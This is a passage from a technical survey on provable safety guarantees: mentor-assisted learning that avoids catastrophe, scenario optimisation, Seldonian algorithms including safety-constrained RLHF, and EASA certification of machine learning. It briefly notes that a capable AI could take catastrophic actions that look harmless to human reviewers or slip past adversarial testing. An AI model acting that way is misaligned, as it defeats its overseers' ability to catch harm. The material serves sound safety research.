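Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and L = 1. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, up to 1 in 20,000 at the middle of the section. The agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe actions in others. If it asks 1,000 times in a million rounds, it never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of survival is about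 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove, by adjusting the number of sections, that any agent that asks for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case as the number of rounds T grows. The result holds when the situations are i.i.d., and even when the agent knows all of them in advance.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The agent can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge that learns by asking the mentor occasional questions at random. It acts on Hedge's choice only if it finds a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action, and otherwise it asks the mentor what to do.

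Hedge limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much harm each difference can do. The product of the two limits tends to zero. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). So a class that is learnable when mistakes are minor is also learnable when they are catastrophic, if the agent can ask for help.

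### Actions that change what comes next

An agent that only has to survive can succeed without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward in environments where actions have lasting effects. The environment can have infinitely many states, and the agent never gets a reset. Regret is the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting state. An agent that enters a trap is therefore penalised for every later step.

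Their algorithm works much like the earlier one. The new step is a proof that avoiding catastrophe also secures reward. The agent never sees its payoffs, so they cannot affect its behaviour, and the survival guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs at once. These include payoffs that measure how closely the agent's actions lead to the same next states as the mentor's would. For those payoffs, the guarantee implies that the agent tends to visit similar states to the mentor and earn similar rewards. Its reward regret is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret, counted as a sum over rounds. Because the catastrophe regret tends to zero, the average reward regret does too.

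Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible mistakes. However, the rates are very slow. Over T steps, the fraction on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe the agent's situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with n = 2 would ask on 10% of a million steps. With n = 10 it would ask on 53%, and getting down to 10% would take 10^22 steps. Describing a conversation or a computer network usually takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly improve the bounds.

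### Acting without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, especially if millions of agents are running. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Acting means following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. It earns at most 1, and there is no fixed limit on how much it can lose. But the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the loss at distance r from the most familiar situation can't exceed L × r.

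Caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not always sufficient. If every situation in T rounds lies at distance T, acting just once might lose about L × T, while never acting might forgo a reward of 1 in every round. The agent can't tell which case it is in without risking that loss, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret vanishes.

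Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted distance, which grows with the number of rounds, and only where earlier results have not shown that acting is harmful. For i.i.d. situations from any fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero, though again very slowly when situations take many numbers to describe. The agent still makes mistakes inside the trusted region, so someone has to decide how large a loss is tolerable. The method also requires that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true of a car on a motorway or a surgical robot mid-operation.

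### What asking for help assumes

Guarantees that rely on a mentor depend on how safe that mentor is. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, the limit on the agent's chance of causing one approaches 10%, not zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost perfectly safe. Kosoy's agent can earn more reward than its adviser, but it depends just as much on the adviser never entering a trap. If an AI system is more capable than its supervisors, a human mentor might not recognise which actions are dangerous.

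The agent also has to know when a situation is unfamiliar. The command to delete a temporary folder may differ by one word from the command to delete the only backup. Local generalization requires a description in which these two commands are far apart. The agent must be able to measure distances in that description correctly, though it doesn't need to know the description. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, and they cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even for classes with a finite VC dimension. Kosoy's method doesn't measure similarity, but it requires a finite number of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

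Finally, the agent must have time to ask its mentor. An agent that makes ten decisions a second and asks about 53% of them would ask more than five questions a second.

### Checking for catastrophes in advance

Christiano had earlier proposed a model without this last requirement. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019), first posted in 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. During training, the developer can show an oracle, such as a human reviewer, any real or imagined record of the agent's observations and actions, and the oracle says whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is acting, it can't consult the oracle. An algorithm's performance consists of its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

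With unlimited access to the oracle, the developer can solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment before each episode, adding any catastrophic record to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until none remains. A competent learner will eventually stop producing catastrophes. But the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so the search is infeasible. Christiano suggests replacing it with adversarial training, in which a second AI system tries to construct situations that make the first one fail. This removes the guarantee, because the second system may miss a situation that later occurs, and he doubts the approach can work on its own.

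A human reviewer may also be an inadequate oracle, because a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore proposes that people and AI systems judge the records together, as a team more competent than the system in training.

The model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls this a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only outcomes, for any catastrophic outcome there is an environment that produces it regardless of what the agent does. The model could avoid this problem by restricting the possible environments or by having the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well, but Shah suspects that the second change would cover only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen.

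## Algorithms that build the guarantee into learning: scenario and Seldonian methods

Christiano's first solution requires running an agent in every possible environment before using it, which is infeasible. Control engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to stay safe under every possible disturbance. In the scenario approach, they sample a limited number of disturbances, find the best design that is safe under all the sampled ones, and bound the probability that a new disturbance will make the design unsafe. Similarly, Seldonian algorithms in machine learning test a trained model against the user's requirement and return no model if the evidence that it meets the requirement is too weak.

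### Sampling the disturbances

Suppose an engineer is choosing ten numbers that control how a drone responds to wind. The drone should use as little power as possible but never drift more than a metre off its path. There are infinitely many possible gusts, and each one rules out some settings. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, studied such problems where the objective is linear and the settings that each disturbance allows form a convex set. In a convex set, any setting on a straight line between two allowed settings is also allowed. Even with these restrictions, designing for every disturbance is often computationally intractable. They proposed drawing N disturbances at random and solving the problem for those alone, which standard software can do quickly.

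The method works because few of the samples affect the design. Suppose the engineer chooses only one number, the motor power to keep in reserve. The strongest of the N gusts determines the smallest sufficient reserve, and removing any other gust would not change it. With two numbers to choose, the best design usually lies at a corner where the limits from two gusts meet. In general, a convex problem with d adjustable numbers has at most d support constraints, which are samples whose removal would change the design.

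If the design fails under one more randomly drawn gust, that gust would be a support constraint in the problem with N + 1 samples. Each of the N + 1 gusts is equally likely to be a support constraint, and at most d of them can be, so the average probability of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

A certificate needs a bound that holds with high probability. Control theorists write β for the confidence parameter, because they use δ for the disturbance. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the design's risk exceeds ε with probability at most

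C(N,0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N,1) ε(1 − ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N,d−1) ε^(d−1)(1 − ε)^(N−d+1).

This is the same sum as in the test-set bound with d − 1 errors. A design tuned on N samples by adjusting d numbers therefore has the same guarantee as a design fixed in advance that failed d − 1 times in N trials. The formula is exact for problems that always have d support constraints. An earlier version of the bound used a union bound over the possible choices of d samples, as compression bounds do. For the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane, where d = 3, the exact formula gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that the strip misses more than 1% of new points. The union bound gives 48, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

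Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler formula for a sufficient number of samples:

N = (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d ).

For the drone, with d = 10, ε = 1% and β of one in a million, N is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800. The exact formula gives only about 3,260. As with the earlier bounds, higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Reducing β to one in a trillion adds only about 2,800 samples under the simpler formula.

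Unlike most bounds for neural networks, this bound can be tighter than one from a held-out test. Suppose the engineer designs the drone's controller with 1,885 of the 3,260 gusts and keeps the other 1,375 for testing, just enough to certify a risk of at most 1% if the controller passes every test. If the problem always has ten support constraints, the controller's average risk is about 0.53%. It would typically fail about seven of the tests, which would raise the test-set bound to about 2.1%.

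In their tutorial, Campi and colleagues design a compensator that cancels noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. They choose two settings to minimise the output's worst variance, which counts as a third variable. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, they needed 5,206 sampled systems. The compensator keeps the variance at or below 1.16 in all but 1% of systems. A compensator designed only for the expected parameter values performed better when those values were right, but its variance exceeded 1.16 on another system in the range.

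Each sample here is a whole system, so the 1% could be one machine in a hundred that always performs badly. The tutorial also notes that the sampling distribution sometimes reflects only how much the designer cares about each case, so that ε is not a failure rate. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) recommends using deterministic methods, which solve the problem for all disturbances at once, where they exist, especially if robustness is critical.

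### Judging the risk after the design

A problem with ten adjustable numbers may turn out to have only two support constraints. Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait and judge*, showed that the engineer can count them after solving the problem and use the count in place of d, at a small cost. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present software that computes the resulting bound. If k samples support the design, the bound is the ε that satisfies

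Nε · P(exactly k violations) = β · P(more than k violations),

where the probabilities refer to N fresh draws that each violate the constraint with probability ε. For the drone with 3,260 gusts and β of one in a million, two supporting samples give a bound of 0.69%. Ten give 1.19%, slightly worse than the 1% that the engineer could have claimed in advance.

The software also lets a designer violate some of the sampled constraints for a penalty. For example, the designer might ignore one freak gust that would otherwise double the drone's power consumption. Every violated sample then counts as a supporting one, so the bound rises.

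The theorem limits how often the method misleads over all samples, but not how often it misleads among designs with a given number of supporting samples. An engineer who sees two supporting samples therefore cannot conclude that, among designs with two supporting samples, at most one in a million has a risk above 0.69%. Such designs could be rare, and most of them could exceed that risk. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot justify such a conclusion. A mild prior assumption about how the number of supporting samples is distributed is enough to justify conditional claims.

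The count also comes too late to help an engineer decide how much data to collect. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) addresses this with bounds that they can compute in advance and that do not depend explicitly on the number of variables.

### Non-convex problems and learned controllers

*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, points out that the original proofs use convexity only to limit the number of supporting samples. If an engineer can limit that number another way, the guarantee still holds. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the after-the-fact method to non-convex problems and to decisions made by any fixed rule, whether or not the rule optimises anything.

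Finding the supporting samples is harder without convexity. In a convex problem, they are usually the samples whose constraints the design only just satisfies. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that in non-convex problems, samples whose constraints are easily satisfied may also affect the design. Suppose a drone can fly to the left or right of a building, and one sampled gust makes the left route unsafe. The drone flies right, where that gust is harmless, but it would have flown left without that sample.

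Neural controllers raise both difficulties. Their training problems are not convex, and even if they were, a million adjustable weights would require about 200 million samples for ε = 1%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids both difficulties by training the whole network with any method and then applying the scenario approach only to the last layer, where the problem is linear. The network's output includes a certificate, a function that proves a lower limit on the probability of reaching a goal safely if it satisfies certain inequalities in every state. The method samples states and guarantees, with high confidence, that the inequalities hold in all but a small fraction of the state space. Because the proof requires them to hold everywhere, the scenario guarantee alone does not limit the probability of an accident.

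*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) samples whole trajectories instead of single states. While training the neural certificate, its algorithm records a subset of trajectories sufficient to reproduce the result. The size of that subset gives a compression bound for new trajectories.

### From simulator to robot

Engineers often generate disturbances in a simulator, so the guarantee applies to simulated disturbances. In 2021 Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues trained robot controllers by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, treating each environment as one example. They also flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. Such a bound covers new environments from the same distribution as the examples. If those examples were simulated, it does not cover errors in how the simulator models the motors, sensors or air.

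The real crash rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of real flights that would end differently from their simulated counterparts. An engineer can establish that share only from real flights, and with enough of them can certify the crash rate without the simulator.

### Seldonian algorithms

In the scenario approach, the designer must be able to write down how each disturbance restricts the design. The user of a learning algorithm usually can't do this, because nobody knows which settings of a network will cause harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, place the burden on the algorithm's designer instead. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive when a model is unacceptable. For the company's filter, g could be the share of unsafe outputs that it misses, minus 1%. The algorithm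 a, given data D, must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the data, as in a PAC bound. Thomas and colleagues named the Seldonian framework after a character from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

A typical Seldonian algorithm first splits the data into two parts. In candidate selection, it uses one part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the later safety test. The safety test uses the other part to compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

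The safety test is an ordinary held-out test, so the guarantee does not depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate. The choice affects only how often a candidate passes. A candidate that barely meets the requirement on the data used to select it will probably fail the safety test, so the algorithm aims for a margin that depends on the size of the test set.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on a reasonable but false assumption. The usual example is Student's t-test, which treats the average of the test results as normally distributed. An algorithm that uses this approximation needs much less data. In a simulated hiring problem, a strict algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while a quasi-Seldonian one needed about 10,000. But the t-test is least reliable for rare, severe failures. If none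 occurs in the test data, the measured variation is too small, and so is the bound.

### Student grades and insulin doses

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their scores on nine entrance exams. They measured discrimination as the difference between the average prediction errors for women and men. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. For three versions of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, run with a limit of 0.05 on this difference and δ = 0.05, the difference was 0.01 to 0.03, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

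Adding a penalty for discrimination to ordinary regression sometimes worked as well, but a user would not know in advance how heavily to weight the penalty. A weight of 1 reduced the difference to 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.26. In a second experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5% for all five. Two existing fairness methods each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition.

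Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for an adult with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Before each meal, a formula calculates the dose from two settings specific to the patient, and a physician supplies a range for each. The algorithm searched within those ranges for better ones and had to avoid making low blood sugar more common, again with δ = 0.05.

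Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. A similar algorithm without the safety test always proposed a change, and it needed about 75 days of data to reduce the chance of making low blood sugar more common to about 5%. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a solution after one month and always did after about five months. None of its solutions made low blood sugar more common. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1.5%, which is below the 5% allowed.

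The patient did spend more time with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. The user could add a constraint for that too, but a Seldonian algorithm protects only against behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. The constraint also only compared each new policy with the physician's original range, so if the original doses are dangerous, equally dangerous new doses still satisfy it.

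### Evaluating a policy without running it

The insulin algorithm had to evaluate new doses using records of old ones. This is off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used off-policy evaluation for high-confidence policy improvement, which returns a new policy only if its expected reward is very likely to be at least as high as a stated baseline.

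The standard tool is importance sampling. For each action in a recorded episode, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of taking that action by the old policy's. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight. The weights are right on average, but they vary more as episodes get longer.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first action 60% of the time. Each step multiplies an episode's importance weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. After 100 steps it is about 50, so 10,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as 200 from the new policy. After 300 steps, they are less informative than one. A Seldonian algorithm with so little effective data would almost always return "no solution found".

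Thomas and colleagues avoided multiplying ratios by choosing the two dose settings at random once a day and keeping them fixed for the whole day. Each day then has a single ratio, however many doses it includes. They compared 27 candidate regions, each covering a quarter of the physician's range, and judged each region by the days whose settings fell inside it. With 180 days of data, each region had about 45 days. A union bound covered all 27 candidates, so this algorithm did not need to split its data. The method can evaluate settings only after someone has taken the risk of trying them.

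### Tuning language models with a safety test

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapted RLHF into a Seldonian algorithm called HC-RLHF. One model scores a response's helpfulness, and another, the cost model, scores its harmfulness. Candidate selection maximises helpfulness while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. The algorithm then uses a t-test on separate prompts to determine whether to return the tuned model.

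In 30 runs of the algorithm on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test, and none had an average cost above the threshold on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows. But the runs used resampled versions of the same data, so the evidence is weaker.

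Another experiment tested five thresholds on a model with 3 billion parameters, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

The guarantee limits the average cost, which can hide severe failures. If 99 of a model's responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero, so the model would meet a threshold of zero. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same after release.

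The cost model's training also doesn't fix the zero point of its scores. The model learns from pairs of responses, and its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could move a safe model above the threshold. Safe RLHF had extra terms in its loss that pushed harmful and harmless responses apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that cost models trained on comparisons can give unsafe scores to responses labelled safe, and replaces them with a classifier trained on absolute labels. Then g can be the share of responses that the classifier flags minus a tolerance. This is easier to interpret, but the classifier's errors still need correcting.

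In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) apply a constraint whenever an AI system chooses an action, such as a chatbot's response. The user sets a maximum probability of harm, and the system chooses the best action among those that a safety classifier, checked against labelled data, rates as within that limit. They prove that the amount of labelled data needed is inversely proportional to the limit, the same relationship as in the rule of three, and call this the first scaling law proved in AI safety research.

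### When there are too few data

In the scenario approach, the designer needs a model of the system to write a constraint that must hold for every sampled disturbance. The samples can come from a simulator, so they are easy to obtain. The user of a Seldonian algorithm only has to recognise bad outcomes, but the samples are labelled examples or records of past decisions, which are often scarce. A scenario bound limits how often a new disturbance breaks the constraint, while a Seldonian constraint usually limits an average, which is a failure rate only if the user scores each outcome as 0 or 1.

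With too few samples, the scenario approach still returns a design, but with a weak bound. If the drone's engineer had only 500 gusts, the simpler formula would bound the risk at 9.5%, and the engineer would have to decide whether to fly. A Seldonian algorithm automates that decision by returning "no solution found" when the bound is too weak.

Thomas and colleagues count this answer as safe. For the diabetes patient, it means keeping the physician's original settings. But a company with no earlier filter to fall back on must either delay its product or release it without a certificate, and a car already on the road can't wait for more data.

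Developers may also be tempted to try again after a refusal. Suppose a company's candidates are all slightly worse than the requirement allows, and it tests each one on fresh data with δ = 0.05. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. The company can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ among them, as it would when testing several candidates on one test set.

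## How aviation regulators use generalization evidence

A Seldonian algorithm withholds a model when the evidence for it is too weak. In aviation, a regulator makes that decision, because developers need its approval before a safety-related system can fly. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers of machine-learning systems to include generalization bounds in their evidence.

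### Why the rules for ordinary software do not fit

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, assumes that engineers write down what a program must do and can trace each piece of code to one of those requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this assumption fails for neural networks because training sets the weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

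Code coverage, one of the usual measures of testing, is also much less useful for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code, since an untested part may hide a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

An aircraft's safety assessment normally includes no failure rate for conventional software. Testing cannot establish rates as low as one failure in a billion hours, so regulators rely on careful development. The care they require depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions that do not affect safety. Developers of a learned model, by contrast, expect some errors and can measure how often they occur.

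### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA's view that the main challenge was to guarantee that what a model learns from sampled data would carry over to unseen data in operation. EASA proposed to address this through "learning assurance", which is systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalizes and is robust.

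EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, in two joint studies between 2019 and 2021. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W:

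1. Engineers set the requirements for the system and its learned component.
2. They collect and label data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate models and the training software.
4. They train models and compare them on the validation set.
5. They evaluate the chosen model on the test set, looking at how well it generalizes and where it fails.
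6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check that the converted model has kept its performance.
8. Independent reviewers check that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers verify the complete system.

Steps 6 and 7 deal with the risk that rounding a model's weights will invalidate its certificate. Cima and colleagues also warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control this reuse carefully.

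### What EASA asks about generalization

EASA set out detailed objectives in Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. Levels 1 and 2 cover systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The document is guidance for developers preparing an application, not law. Two of its learning-management objectives concern bounds:

- **LM-04:** "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."
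- **LM-14:** "The applicant should verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set."

EASA defines the generalization gap as the difference between a model's training error and its expected error in operation. As an example of a bound on this gap, it gives a formula based on the VC dimension d:

gap < √( ( d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ).

For half-planes, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of 5.4 percentage points. An applicant should treat the formula as an illustration, because the usual textbook version has a slightly larger numerator and gives 5.8 points. The eight-layer, million-parameter network from the section on classical bounds has a VC dimension above 10 million, so narrowing its gap to one point would take at least 1.2 trillion images.

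Citing the first Daedalean study, EASA concedes that bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves room for sharper bounds in future and, for now, accepts bounds from testing that do not depend on the model's complexity. It notes that these require a large test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that a network's risk is at most one percentage point above its test error. EASA therefore still demands bounds, but the demand is softer because an ordinary test can satisfy it.

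This concession weakens LM-14. Checking a bound against the test set reveals nothing new if the developer computed the bound from that same test set, and no test result can contradict a vacuous bound.

EASA also says developers should verify the i.i.d. assumption by checking that they sampled their data independently and from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests. It warns that these tests may be inadequate for images, because nobody can list every possible background. One alternative from the first Daedalean study is a discriminator, a function that estimates whether data belong to the intended distribution. If a discriminator detects no difference, one may still exist, as with the divergence estimates in the section on distribution shift.

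For safety-related systems, EASA describes an independent test set as one that shares no data points with the training and validation sets. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart would meet that condition with one in the training set and the other in the test set, although they are almost the same picture. To get a valid bound, a developer should reserve whole flights, and perhaps whole airports, for testing.

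### From errors per image to failures per flight

The first Daedalean study looked at a network that uses a camera to guide landings, and the second at one that detects other aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe how a safety assessment could use a network's generalization guarantee together with filters, which combine results from successive images, and monitors, which check for unsuitable inputs. This is difficult because the guarantee limits errors per image, while aviation rules limit failures per flight hour.

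Suppose a landing system takes ten images a second during a two-minute approach, or 1,200 in all, and its network misplaces the runway in 1% of them. If one wrong image could mislead the aircraft and errors were independent, almost every approach would fail. If a filter ignored brief jumps, so that the system failed only after five wrong images in a row, the chance of failure would fall to about one in eight million per approach, still assuming independent errors.

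But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. If an error follows an error 90% of the time, an approach contains about 1.2 runs of errors on average, and two thirds of those runs last at least five images, so the system fails about 0.8 times per approach even though the error rate per image is still 1%. A bound on the error rate per image therefore does not limit the failure rate per flight unless the developer also knows how errors cluster. The developer can avoid this problem by treating each approach as one trial. By the rule of three, 300 independent approaches without a failure show that at most 1% of approaches fail.

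A monitor does not necessarily reduce testing. Suppose the network fails on 1% of approaches, and the developer wants a monitor that misses at most 1% of those failures, so that undetected failures occur in at most one approach in 10,000. To show that the monitor meets this target, the developer needs about 300 failures, all caught, and collecting them takes about 30,000 approaches. Testing the complete system would also take about 30,000 approaches without an undetected failure. The developer could cause failures deliberately in a simulator, but the monitor might do worse on failures that arise naturally.

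Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned models only below assurance levels A and B, the two strictest, and only if developers train them on labelled data before installation. They attribute the limit on levels to a lack of operating experience and accepted methods.

The limit also falls close to where testing becomes impractical. Level C usually applies to functions whose failure would have major but not hazardous consequences, and regulators generally allow such failures about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that a function meets that rate takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would complete in 300 days. For hazardous failures, the allowed rate is usually a hundred times lower, and the same fleet would need about 82 years.

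### What the MLEAP project found practicable

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out how developers could meet these objectives. The project ended in May 2024. According to EASA (2024), the European Union provided €1.475 million. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis carried out the work.

In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several generalization bounds on small public data sets, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They report that the bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. They consider a precise bound a reason for more confidence that performance on the test data will persist.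 The bounds also behaved differently across network designs, so a result for one design was a poor guide to another. Like Jiang and colleagues, they warn that some measures based on the size of the weights give worse values for networks that generalize better.

Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing bounds with other methods, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated average probability. They also want developers to analyse individual errors, because a model with 95% accuracy could make all its errors in the same dangerous situation.

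Statistical evidence is easiest to collect for a surrogate model, a network that imitates an existing calculation. The developer can label any number of test inputs by running the original calculation, so millions of tests may take little effort. EASA allows the test data for surrogate models to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The networks in the drone task are surrogates for a finite set of lookup tables. A developer can compare them with the tables at every entry and needs statistics or formal proof only for inputs between the entries. A network that detects a runway in camera images has no such reference, so its developer has to collect and label real images.

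### Where the rules stand

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, are based on Issue 2 of the concept paper. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. AIN reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Public comments closed in March 2026, but as of September 10 EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

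In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers how they verify a model's performance, generalization and robustness, but did not mention bounds.

More detailed methods should come from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard drafted by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document.

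The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is another surrogate for a slower algorithm, and it is rated level D, which means its failure would have only minor consequences. Collins's initial submission described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results.

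Medical regulators also emphasise testing. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. None calls for a generalization bound, but the principle on test data is more specific than EASA's rule about shared data points. Under that principle, developers should address every potential source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, data acquisition methods and sites.

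### Whether the demand for bounds is worthwhile

A bound that is too loose to be informative cannot support a certification argument, and EASA and the MLEAP researchers largely agree with this criticism for large networks. The best reply is that to compute a valid bound, a developer must first define the operating conditions, sample from them properly and choose a confidence level. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes defining the operating domain as crucial to the developer's argument. It also notes that regulators have not yet specified tools or methods for meeting the objectives.

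The reply justifies asking for a bound, but not for one based on the model's complexity, because a test-set bound requires the same preparation. Unlike an accuracy figure, a test-set bound also accounts for the size of the test set. Two developers might both report 95% accuracy, one from 100 test images and the other from 10,000. At 95% confidence, the first can claim an error rate of at most 10.2% and the second at most 5.4%. A complexity bound is worth adding for a small network or when test data are scarce.

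A regulator cannot use either kind of bound to check whether the developer has defined the operating domain correctly. If the domain and the data leave out snow-covered runways, even a tight, valid bound is no evidence that the system can land in snow.

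## What a guarantee against catastrophic AI behaviour would need

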